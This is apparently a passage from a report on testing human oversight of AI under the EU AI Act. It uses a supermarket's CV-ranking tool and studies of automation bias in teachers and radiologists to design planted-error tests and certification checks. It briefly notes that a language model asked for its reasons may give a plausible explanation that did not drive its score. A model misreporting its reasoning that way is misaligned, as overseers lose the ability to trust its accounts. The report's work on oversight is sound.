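| Recruiters practise spotting wrong rankings | Maker supplies the exercise, supermarket runs it | Each recruiter's results, including the errors they missed | Signatures confirming that staff have read a warning |
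| Recruiters have the time and authority to disagree | Supermarket | Time stamps showing at most 60 applications per recruiter per day, and overrides that took effect without a manager's approval | A job description that mentions oversight |

The first requirement may be hard to meet if the tool uses another company's language model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements for recruitment systems into 488 questions for developers. One question is what information and tools help overseers interpret a score. A developer can examine how parts of a CV affect an open model's internal calculations, but with a closed model it has to infer the reasons for a score from outputs and whatever the supplier discloses. Asking the model for its reasons is not enough, because it might give a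 plausible one that had no influence on the score. The assessor in the example therefore edits the CVs and checks that the scores change.

The evidence for the fourth requirement doesn't exist until the supermarket starts using the tool. To include this requirement, a certifier would have to visit the supermarket and every other customer to look at their records. The tool's maker could make those visits easier by recording review times and overrides automatically, but each customer would still be responsible for employing enough recruiters.

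## Do human overseers catch AI errors?

Experts often leave AI errors uncorrected, even when they have the power to fix them and can easily see the right answer. They also give too little weight to good AI advice, so simply making them more suspicious would not solve the problem. But a large Swedish trial found that breast screening worked better with AI. Comparing that trial with the less encouraging studies helps show what overseers need.

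Most of the evidence comes from medicine and teaching, where experts can usually agree on a right answer. Recruiters seldom learn whether they rejected the wrong person, so errors may be even harder for them to spot.

### Teachers and wrong scores

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a suggested score of 5 out of 10 for a student's work and then choose a final score. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 points, which made the suggestion too harsh, while the rest saw work that deserved 2, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested score to either a colleague or an AI system.

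When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI ended up an average of 1.58 points away from the correct score, compared with 1.38 points for those who thought it came from a colleague. The difference is about 14%, or 22% after the researchers adjust for characteristics such as the teachers' age, subject and county. When the suggestion was too lenient, the averages were 1.81 points under the AI label and 1.93 under the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

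Teachers corrected the suggested scores poorly under either label. Every suggestion was wrong by 3 points, and the final scores were still wrong by about 1.5 points or more. The suggestion probably pulled teachers towards 5, but the experiment couldn't measure how strongly because no group graded without a suggestion.

The teachers deferred to AI even though they distrusted it. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers rated AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, but that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look competent. But they asked about competence only after the grading, so some teachers may have been justifying the score they had just given.

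The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. In the Monash University press release *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou calls this concerning because such people often lead the adoption of AI in schools. The paper's claims are more cautious because the differences between the groups are uncertain.

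If recruiters react in the same way, the ranking tool's most harmful mistakes could also be the ones that go uncorrected. An interviewer may notice that an applicant's score was too high, but applicants with wrongly low scores never get an interview.

### Radiologists who discount good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a different problem among 227 radiologists. The radiologists judged chest X-rays of past patients with an AI system's estimate of the chance of disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers.

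The AI, a research model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their average accuracy. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI never received, reduced their average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence:

final log-odds of disease = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

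Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and the AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its estimate should multiply them. A perfect reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist sees a 20% chance of disease, and the AI has independent evidence that should multiply the odds by eight. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 2:1, a 67% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist raises the estimate only to about 34%.

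The radiologists also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although it had examined the same image. If a faint shadow misleads them both, the AI's agreement adds little, but the radiologists counted it as new evidence. This helps explain why the quality of their judgements hardly changed on average. Their judgements improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and got worse when it was uncertain. A recruiter could make the same mistake by feeling reassured that the ranking tool also ranks a candidate highly, when the same well-worded CV has influenced both assessments.

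### Mistakes that AI introduces

An AI system can improve people's work overall and still lead them into errors they would not have made alone. Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for torn ligaments in knee scans, with and without AI. The clinicians did better with AI, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes they made with it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability law, cites this result as an example of Article 14 failing.

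The figure is a share of the mistakes, though, not of all the diagnoses. Suppose clinicians make 150 mistakes in 1,000 diagnoses on their own and 100 with AI. About 45 of those 100 would come from following the AI, but patients as a group would still be better off. Anyone judging whether oversight works needs the total to see whether the AI helps and the share to see how much better the overseers could do.

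Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of medical studies. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

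An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Similarly, if the ranking tool highlighted possible problems in CVs, recruiters might stop looking for others.

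People are also bad at resisting wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from AI or a human expert. Medical training may not help much. DHInsights reports experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors were no better than lay people at noticing that an AI system had misclassified patients.

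These experiments contain far more errors than most working systems produce, so they exaggerate how much harm overseers let through in a normal week. They may also make each error easier to catch. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to notice a mistake when the system has usually been reliable and they are multitasking near the end of a shift. A recruiter who has seen 500 sensible rankings may be less alert to the next bad one than a laboratory participant who sees an error every few minutes.

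### Why the Swedish trial went better

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in Sweden's ordinary screening programme to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the mammograms of women at low or intermediate risk, and two read those of women at high risk, with the AI marking suspicious areas.

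Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

This result is compatible with the experiments on automation bias because it measures the whole programme, not how often radiologists corrected the AI. If an AI system helps radiologists find ten more cancers but causes them to miss three they would otherwise have caught, they find seven more overall. The AI's errors were presumably also much rarer than in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

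The task and the workflow probably helped too. When the AI marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at that spot, but a recruiter who sees a score of 43 for a job applicant has nothing similar to check. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its output, though nobody has tested this directly. The Swedish programme also used the AI to direct second radiologists to the riskiest cases, where they would be most useful. Expertise is a less likely explanation, because the radiologists in the discouraging studies were professionals as well.

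Even the same task can produce different results in different conditions. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) describes an experiment with 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, radiologists detected 75% of the cancers and correctly cleared 86% of the healthy women. Without it, they detected 81% and cleared 67%. When radiologists had originally screened the same women, they had detected 61% and cleared 98%. Radiologists in the experiment seem to have become much quicker to suspect cancer because it was so common, and an AI calibrated for ordinary screening made them less quick to suspect it.

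The Swedish trial also leaves open some questions about patients' health. ecancer's news report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI support reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%, but the trial's estimate is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths.

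### Overseeing a system that performs better

An overseer who is worse at a task than the AI may do more harm than good by overruling it. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

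Later studies offer possible explanations and exceptions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lost benefit to specific reasoning errors, and the Swedish trial shows that a well-designed workflow can beat the usual human standard in ordinary practice. A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, fits the older pattern. Fifty physicians worked on difficult written cases. Their median score was 76% with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it the wrong questions or rejected good answers, but the trial did not establish which.

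Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually assign each X-ray either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who cannot see the AI's estimate. The AI would handle the cases in which it is confident, and radiologists would handle many of the others. For one common finding, radiologists would be involved in 51% of cases even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, and would work without AI in most of those. The calculation assumes that radiologists keep making the same reasoning errors, so better training could change the conclusion. A hospital that followed this advice would need another way to oversee the cases the AI decides alone, such as regularly reviewing a sample.

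People can still contribute information that a better-performing system lacks. In the chest X-ray study, an ideal combination of the AI's estimates and the radiologists' judgements would have ranked a diseased case above a healthy one 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone. In hiring, for example, a recruiter might know that an applicant's last three employers all closed down, which would explain a series of short jobs.

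Overseers can also look for patterns that don't show up in a single case. Sánchez describes a commercial model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the overall error rate. A person who compares alerts with outcomes every month can find such a problem, even if they are no better than the model at predicting sepsis.

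Finally, a person can question what a system is built to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that selected US patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm selected too few Black patients. It predicted costs accurately, so improving its accuracy would not have solved the problem. Similarly, a ranking tool could accurately predict which applicants will stay for a year while favouring those who have no other options.

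### Loss of skill

Overseers can become worse at a task if AI does it for them. The most direct evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which Sánchez reviews. The doctors performed colonoscopies to look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before their centres introduced AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of examinations without AI.

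Other changes over those months, such as a different mix of patients, could explain some of the drop, and the study doesn't show whether the drop lasted. But in a separate randomised trial, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, so a system could help doctors while they use it and still make them worse at working without it. That would weaken one of the main safeguards in Article 14, because the supermarket can safely stop a faulty ranking tool only if its recruiters can still choose staff without it.

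*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes regular practice without AI, just as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. This is sensible, but a little practice may not be enough. The Polish doctors performed 648 examinations without AI during the second period, or about 34 each, and still found fewer growths.

### Blame without control

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against relying on overseers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. The policies can therefore make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shift responsibility from the officials who chose it to the employees who use it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at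 all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before deploying the algorithm.

Newer evidence makes the first part of his argument look too general. The Swedish radiologists did better with AI than without it, and the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues erred partly because they trusted the AI too little. But these studies strengthen his case for testing oversight in advance, because results vary so much with task and workflow that nobody can assume a new arrangement will work.

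Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following wrong AI advice, or for ignoring advice that was correct. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has now received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) proposes compensating injured patients without requiring proof that somebody was at fault. Its premise is that automation bias can be reduced but not reliably removed, so it is unfair to treat every lapse as carelessness. The same reasoning applies to a recruiter who has 24 seconds for each application. But compensation would not give the supermarket a reason to hire a second recruiter unless the supermarket or the tool's maker had to pay the compensation.

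### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Money and general training have not proved reliable solutions. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI received either ordinary AI suggestions or suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. Those who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them from the errors. Megalokonomou is developing a course that shows teachers how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, which is more specific than telling them that AI makes mistakes.

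Explanations of AI output have also been less helpful than hoped. In a study reported by AuntMinnieEurope in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians in 13 US states nine cases of hospital patients. Systematically biased AI made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and pictures showing which parts of an image had influenced the AI did not prevent this. Written reasons might work better. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), in which some teachers see a suggested grade with a one-sentence rationale, some see the grade alone, and some see no suggestion.

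Another approach is to hide the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated from existing results that this would have reduced automation bias in their knee study by 41.7%, but they did not test it with clinicians. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) explored a similar method, in which a second model decides which predictions to withhold. This method is limited by how well the second model recognises the first one's errors.

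There is better evidence for changing the order of work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This worked better than the conventional arrangement. The radiologists had already made their judgments, so a low score could not reassure them, although a high score could still influence the discussion.

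The supermarket could copy this arrangement. Recruiters would choose their own candidates first, then look again at anyone they had passed over but the tool had ranked highly. But they would have to read all 300 applications instead of the tool's top 20, which would remove most of the time savings that made the tool attractive.

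## How can a certifier test whether oversight works?

The same kind of oversight can work in one workplace and fail in another, so a certifier has to examine each arrangement. Inspecting documents takes little effort, but they can make useless oversight look sound. Watching overseers handle outputs known to be wrong is much more informative, although it can take weeks of staff time. The certifier must also count the correct outputs that overseers reject, because people who catch most of a system's errors can still introduce more errors than they remove.

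### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect tests of oversight to fall between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor turns Article 14 of the AI Act into a checklist. Their sample checklist covers whether overseers know that they may trust AI too much, whether they have had adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button.

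A supermarket could satisfy every item on an auditor's checklist even if its recruiter approves 600 rankings in an afternoon without reading one. The auditor could keep adding items indefinitely, such as a maximum shift length, but most would still describe the conditions for oversight rather than its results. Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company justifies its choices only afterwards.

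The certifier can also run an experiment. Overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when necessary and replace bad decisions with good ones. Researchers can also compare two arrangements, such as oversight with and without explanations of the system's scores.

Experiments provide direct evidence, but they require people who know how to study human behaviour, and the results may not transfer. Recruiters who notice when an AI system misreads a CV might miss the same error in a different interface, and their success is weak evidence that loan officers would catch errors too. It is also unclear how often to repeat an experiment, since a software update or a change of staff could alter the result.

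Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. If recruiters have no way to stop the ranking tool, for instance, it fails the checklist and no experiment is needed. If the tool has a stop button and the recruiters are trained, but the log shows that they approve nearly every ranking within seconds, the certifier should test them in an experiment.

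This order saves money, but it relies on the checklist to detect problems. A supermarket with excellent paperwork and inattentive recruiters would wrongly pass. A certifier could reduce that risk by also running experiments at a few randomly chosen workplaces that passed the checklist. Experiments can also improve the checklist. If several studies found that recruiters miss far more errors after 60 applications in a day, an auditor could learn a lot about oversight by checking how many applications each recruiter handles daily.

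### Hits and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from background noise. Here the signal is a wrong output, and the overseer has to pick it out from the right ones. Two rates describe the results:

hit rate H = wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs

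false-alarm rate F = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI at work, points out that a test rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors people catch. A recruiter who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The paper recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. In recruitment, the equivalent is an unusual applicant whom the tool has ranked correctly, such as a former fairground manager near the top of the list for a job supervising a shop floor.

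The theory combines the two rates to separate an overseer's ability from their caution:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Sensitivity measures how well the overseer distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones, and is zero for someone who guesses. Doctors use the same word for the hit rate alone. The threshold measures how much evidence the overseer wants before rejecting an output. An overseer with a high threshold rejects an output only when nearly sure it is wrong, while one with a negative threshold rejects it on slight suspicion.

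For a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the sensitivity is 0.524 + 1.282, or about 1.81, and the threshold is about 0.38. The distinction is useful because recruiters with low sensitivity may need better information or more time, while those with an unsuitable threshold may only need clearer instructions about which mistakes matter most.

The formulas don't work when a short test produces a perfect score, because z is infinite at 100%. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors. A recruiter who catches all eight planted errors then gets a hit rate of 8.5 ÷ 9, or 94%.

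### When oversight adds errors

Suppose the ranking tool makes 1,000 recommendations to invite or turn down an applicant, and 50 of them are wrong. Recruiters with the rates above catch 35 of the errors and miss 15. They also reject 95 of the 950 correct recommendations. If each of those rejections leads to a wrong decision, the number of errors rises from 50 to 110.

The recruiters have prevented 35 errors and created 95. Their work is worthwhile only if catching an error matters more than about 2.7 times (95 ÷ 35) as much as wrongly rejecting a correct output. Catching a missed tumour may well matter that much more than avoiding an unnecessary second scan. In recruitment, it depends on the direction of the mistake. Somebody loses a chance at a job if a recruiter wrongly overrules an invitation, whereas wrongly overruling a refusal means the supermarket holds an unnecessary interview.

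The assumption that every wrongful rejection creates an error is pessimistic, because a recruiter might doubt a recommendation, read the CV and reach the same conclusion as the tool. If the recruiters correct all 35 errors they catch, they reduce the total number of errors as long as fewer than 35 of the 95 wrongful rejections end in a bad decision. But overseers may spot an error and correct it badly, as many of the Greek teachers did when they moved a wrong score only part of the way to the right one. A test should therefore record the final decision as well as the objection.

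These numbers depend heavily on the threshold, even when the recruiters' sensitivity stays at 1.81. The table again assumes that every wrongful rejection creates an error.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Right outputs rejected | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 45 | 285 | 290 |
| 70% | 10% | 35 | 95 | 110 |
| 40% | 2% | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 10 | 4 | 44 |

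Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so recruiters who are more suspicious tend to reject many right outputs. If rejecting a right output matters as much as accepting a wrong one, the best threshold reduces total mistakes only from 50 to about 44, and at that threshold the recruiters let most errors through. They would need higher sensitivity to do much better.

Signal detection theory also gives a rule for the best threshold. An overseer should reject an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

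β = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (harm of a wrongful rejection ÷ benefit of a caught error)

If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the ideal threshold, β, is 19. The recruiters with the 70% hit rate use a threshold of about 2, which would be ideal if catching an error mattered nearly ten times as much as avoiding a wrongful rejection. A certifier can't say whether these recruiters are too suspicious until somebody has decided how much each mistake matters.

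### A test for the ranking tool

The certifier could give recruiters a set of applications for which it knows the right recommendations, after making some of the tool's recommendations wrong. The number of planted errors depends on the precision required. To estimate a hit rate of about 70% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the certifier needs

n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 81

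independent errors. If the tool is normally wrong in 5% of cases, 81 errors belong among 1,620 applications. At 60 applications per recruiter per day, the test takes 27 working days, or about a week and a half for a team of four. The other 1,539 applications are enough to estimate a 10% false-alarm rate to within about 1.5 points.

Experts must agree that the planted errors are errors. For example, the tool might overlook a required food-hygiene certificate or read a two-year job as two months. The test therefore reveals little about debatable cases, such as whether a good reference makes up for a short career. Langer, Lazar and Baum see the same difficulty with competing definitions of fairness.

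Some of the test errors must score good applicants too low. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated recruitment by the UK's data protection regulator, found frequent signs that hiring managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager trained to review every score only glanced at candidates marked red before rejecting them. If recruiters catch 36 of 40 errors that favour an applicant and 20 of 40 that harm one, they catch 70% overall but miss half of the errors that harm applicants. The certifier should report the catch rate for each type of error separately, which may require a larger test.

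Spain's AI agency wants planted errors kept to test environments, but airports plant them during live work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was not real, and screeners whose monthly results are too low have to retrain. A supermarket could also add invented applicants to its queue, as long as somebody removes them before any invitations go out and gives their places to real people. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests a related method, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information.

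#### Normal working conditions

A recruiter with an hour for each CV would catch errors that the same recruiter misses under a normal workload. Time pressure also affects how people work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops explored how people experienced the work, so they do not show which approach catches the most errors. But a certifier would need to test under time pressure to see how overseers choose what to check.

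The team's result is more reliable than any one recruiter's, because each recruiter sees only about 20 planted errors, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. Airports face the same problem when they test security screeners. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling enough results before judging a screener, and using a large collection of planted items that represents the real threats.

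#### A comparison and a pass mark

The EDPS (2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Demonstrating an impact requires a comparison. The certifier can already work out what would have happened without the recruiters by counting the errors that would remain if every recommendation stood. It could also ask similar recruiters to assess some of the applications without the tool. That takes more staff time, but it shows whether the supermarket would be better off not using the tool.

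The certifier should set the pass mark before the test, including how much each kind of mistake counts. In the worked case, the recruiters pass if a caught error counts three times as much as a wrongful rejection but fail if it counts twice as much, so a company that could choose the figure afterwards would choose three. In its toolkit, the ICO likewise expects organisations to write down the sample size, target accuracy and tolerance in a test plan.

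The pass mark should also allow for chance. To be reasonably sure that the true hit rate is above 60%, the certifier needs to see a test score higher than 60%. With 81 planted errors, the recruiters would have to catch at least 57.

#### A stop drill

A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving, but it is less clear what stopping safely means for recruitment software. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, lists this as an open problem for systems that do not act in real time.

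A certifier can run a drill on a test copy of the tool by introducing an obvious fault without warning, such as giving every applicant the same score. The certifier records how long the recruiters take to notice, whether they can stop the tool without a manager's approval, and whether any rejection emails still go out. The recruiters then finish the job by hand. If two recruiters can each assess 30 applications a day without the tool, a list of 300 takes them five days. If invitations are due in three days, they will be reluctant to stop the tool during a real fault. The ICO's toolkit suggests arranging a fallback in advance and agreeing how long to use it while developers repair the system.

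### Why many planted errors can flatter the result

A certifier could save a lot of time by making half of the recommendations wrong. The test would then need only 162 applications to include the 81 errors, and the recruiters could review these applications between them in less than three working days. But the recruiters would soon notice how often the tool was wrong and start rejecting more of its output.

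In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for targets such as letters, weapons in luggage or signs of disease. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Professionals and novices showed no clear difference. In some studies, the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30% or 40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

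In the earlier table, the same recruiters might catch 90% of errors in a test where half of the recommendations are wrong, but only 70% at work, where their false-alarm rate would also fall from 30% to 10%. A certifier who reported only the hit rate from the test would make the oversight look better than it is. Sensitivity would be about the same in both settings, but it does not on its own show how many errors get through.

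Most of these studies asked people to find objects in pictures, and reading CVs may be different. Smaller studies also found larger shifts, so the average may be too high. But the direction of the effect is consistent enough that a certifier should keep planted errors about as rare as real ones, or at least report how common the planted errors were.

Caruso and colleagues also found larger shifts when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Recruiters seldom get this feedback at work, so the certifier should withhold it until the end of the test.

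Planted errors can improve the performance they are supposed to measure. Becker and colleagues showed 102 students displays of Ls and asked them to look for a letter T, which appeared in one display in ten. When the researchers added 50 displays with a known T and gave feedback on those, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. If every error planted for a week is a missing food-hygiene certificate, recruiters may become very good at spotting missing certificates but no better at spotting misread dates. The certifier should therefore plant many kinds of error.

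A supermarket could use this effect by planting a few errors all year round, as airports do. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases improved detection no more than having two people screen every image.

These findings also suggest that certifiers need to retest overseers when a tool improves. If an update reduces the tool's error rate from 5% to 1%, recruiters may become less ready to object and miss a larger share of the remaining errors. Applicants would probably still benefit overall, but the hit rate from the earlier test would no longer be valid.

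### Handover, error detection and synergy

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this.

- **Handover** means that people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Recruiters do this when the tool can't read a photographed CV.
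- **Error detection** means that people recognise a bad output which the system presents as normal, and decide whether to override it.
- **Synergy** means that people correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone. At its best, people and AI together perform better than either would separately.

The stop drill tests handover, and the hit rate measures error detection. Testing for synergy requires the false-alarm rate and comparisons of the recruiters and tool together with each alone. Suppose the tool alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and recruiters alone make 80. If recruiters using the tool make 40, there is synergy because they make fewer errors than either does alone.

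A certifier who required only a good hit rate would approve the recruiters who raise the number of errors from 50 to 110. By Gaube and colleagues' definition, the recruiters' oversight would be effective only if the errors they caught were much more harmful than the ones they caused. Requiring full synergy may be too strict, since people and AI did not achieve it on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. A reasonable minimum is that the recruiters' final decisions cause less harm than the tool's recommendations would have caused, with harm measured by the weights set before the test.

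Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for documenting oversight. It first covers the task, the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. It then covers the overseers, their goals, their authority and any technology that helps them, and finally how they monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. The template has separate entries for people who watch individual outputs, people who watch overall performance and people who enforce the rules. For the ranking tool, a certifier would need a different test for each group.

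| Type of oversight | Who does it | What they watch | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A recruiter | Each recommendation | Errors planted among ordinary applications |
| Systemic | An analyst at the tool's maker | Scores and error rates across many applicants | An artificial drop in the scores of people with career breaks |
| Compliance | The supermarket's compliance officer | Complaints and legal duties | An invented complaint serious enough to justify suspending the tool |

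The systemic test covers faults that, like those of the sepsis model, are hard to see one case at a time.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four uses of AI, including a system that scores recorded job interviews. When the audio is poor, the system can mistranscribe applicants, especially those whose first language is not English, and so give them lower scores. A hiring manager gets a warning about poor transcripts and can ignore the score, while a technician watches for differences between groups. Filling in the template showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

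The template is much better than a checklist, but it only describes oversight. In the recruitment example, overseers decide when to intervene according to their training, duties and "own discretion", and there is no numerical threshold for when a transcript is too poor to use. A certifier could use the completed template to find out who is supposed to catch which problem, and then test whether they do.

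### Who could run the tests

Laux and Ruschemeier's objection to making providers responsible for automation bias also applies to testing. The company that makes the ranking tool can plant errors, record review times and change the screen, but it cannot set a supermarket's workload. The supermarket may not be able to alter the tool's output or see why a score is wrong. The tool may also run on a third company's language model. Punzi and colleagues warn that missing information from the model's supplier can leave a provider without the evidence it needs for compliance and make it harder for the deployer to oversee the system.

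Each party also has reasons to make the test easy. The tool's maker might plant only glaring errors, and the supermarket might tell its recruiters which week the test will run. An independent certifier could choose the errors, keep the answers secret and set the dates, while the maker supplies the software and the supermarket supplies the staff.

Testing could happen in two stages. Before sale, the certifier would test the tool with experienced recruiters in a simulated office to see whether competent people can oversee it at a given workload. After sale, each customer would run a shorter test with its own staff, using material from the tool's maker. The ICO's toolkit similarly tells organisations to keep the provider's and the deployer's review processes separate.

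Running the full test at 50 customers would take 1,350 recruiter-days. The certifier could instead visit five of them, chosen at random, which would take 135 recruiter-days, and check the other customers' logs for signs of trouble, such as very short review times. Pooling the results of a few planted errors from every customer would take even less time, but the average could be good even if nobody at one supermarket read the applications.

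Whichever method the certifier uses, the certificate should state the conditions of the test, for example that the recruiters were trained and reviewed at most 60 applications a day. A supermarket that gives each recruiter 200 applications a day could not rely on that certificate, and the tool's log would show the higher number.

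## Who checks the certifiers and the people who write the standards?

The applicant for certification usually chooses and pays the independent certifier. Suppose the maker of the ranking tool gets quotes from two certifiers. One wants 3,000 test applications and a week with the supermarket's recruiters. The other would accept the company's own test report, charge half as much and finish by Friday. The company could pick the second without anyone being corrupt, and a certifier that keeps losing customers this way will be tempted to require less evidence.

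The people who write the requirements can have a similar conflict, because many work for companies that will have to meet those requirements.

### What the usual safeguards can catch

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Certifiers without qualified staff or proper procedures | A lenient judgement in a tidy file |
| Impartiality rules | A certifier that advises a client and then certifies the result | The wish to keep a client who pays every year |
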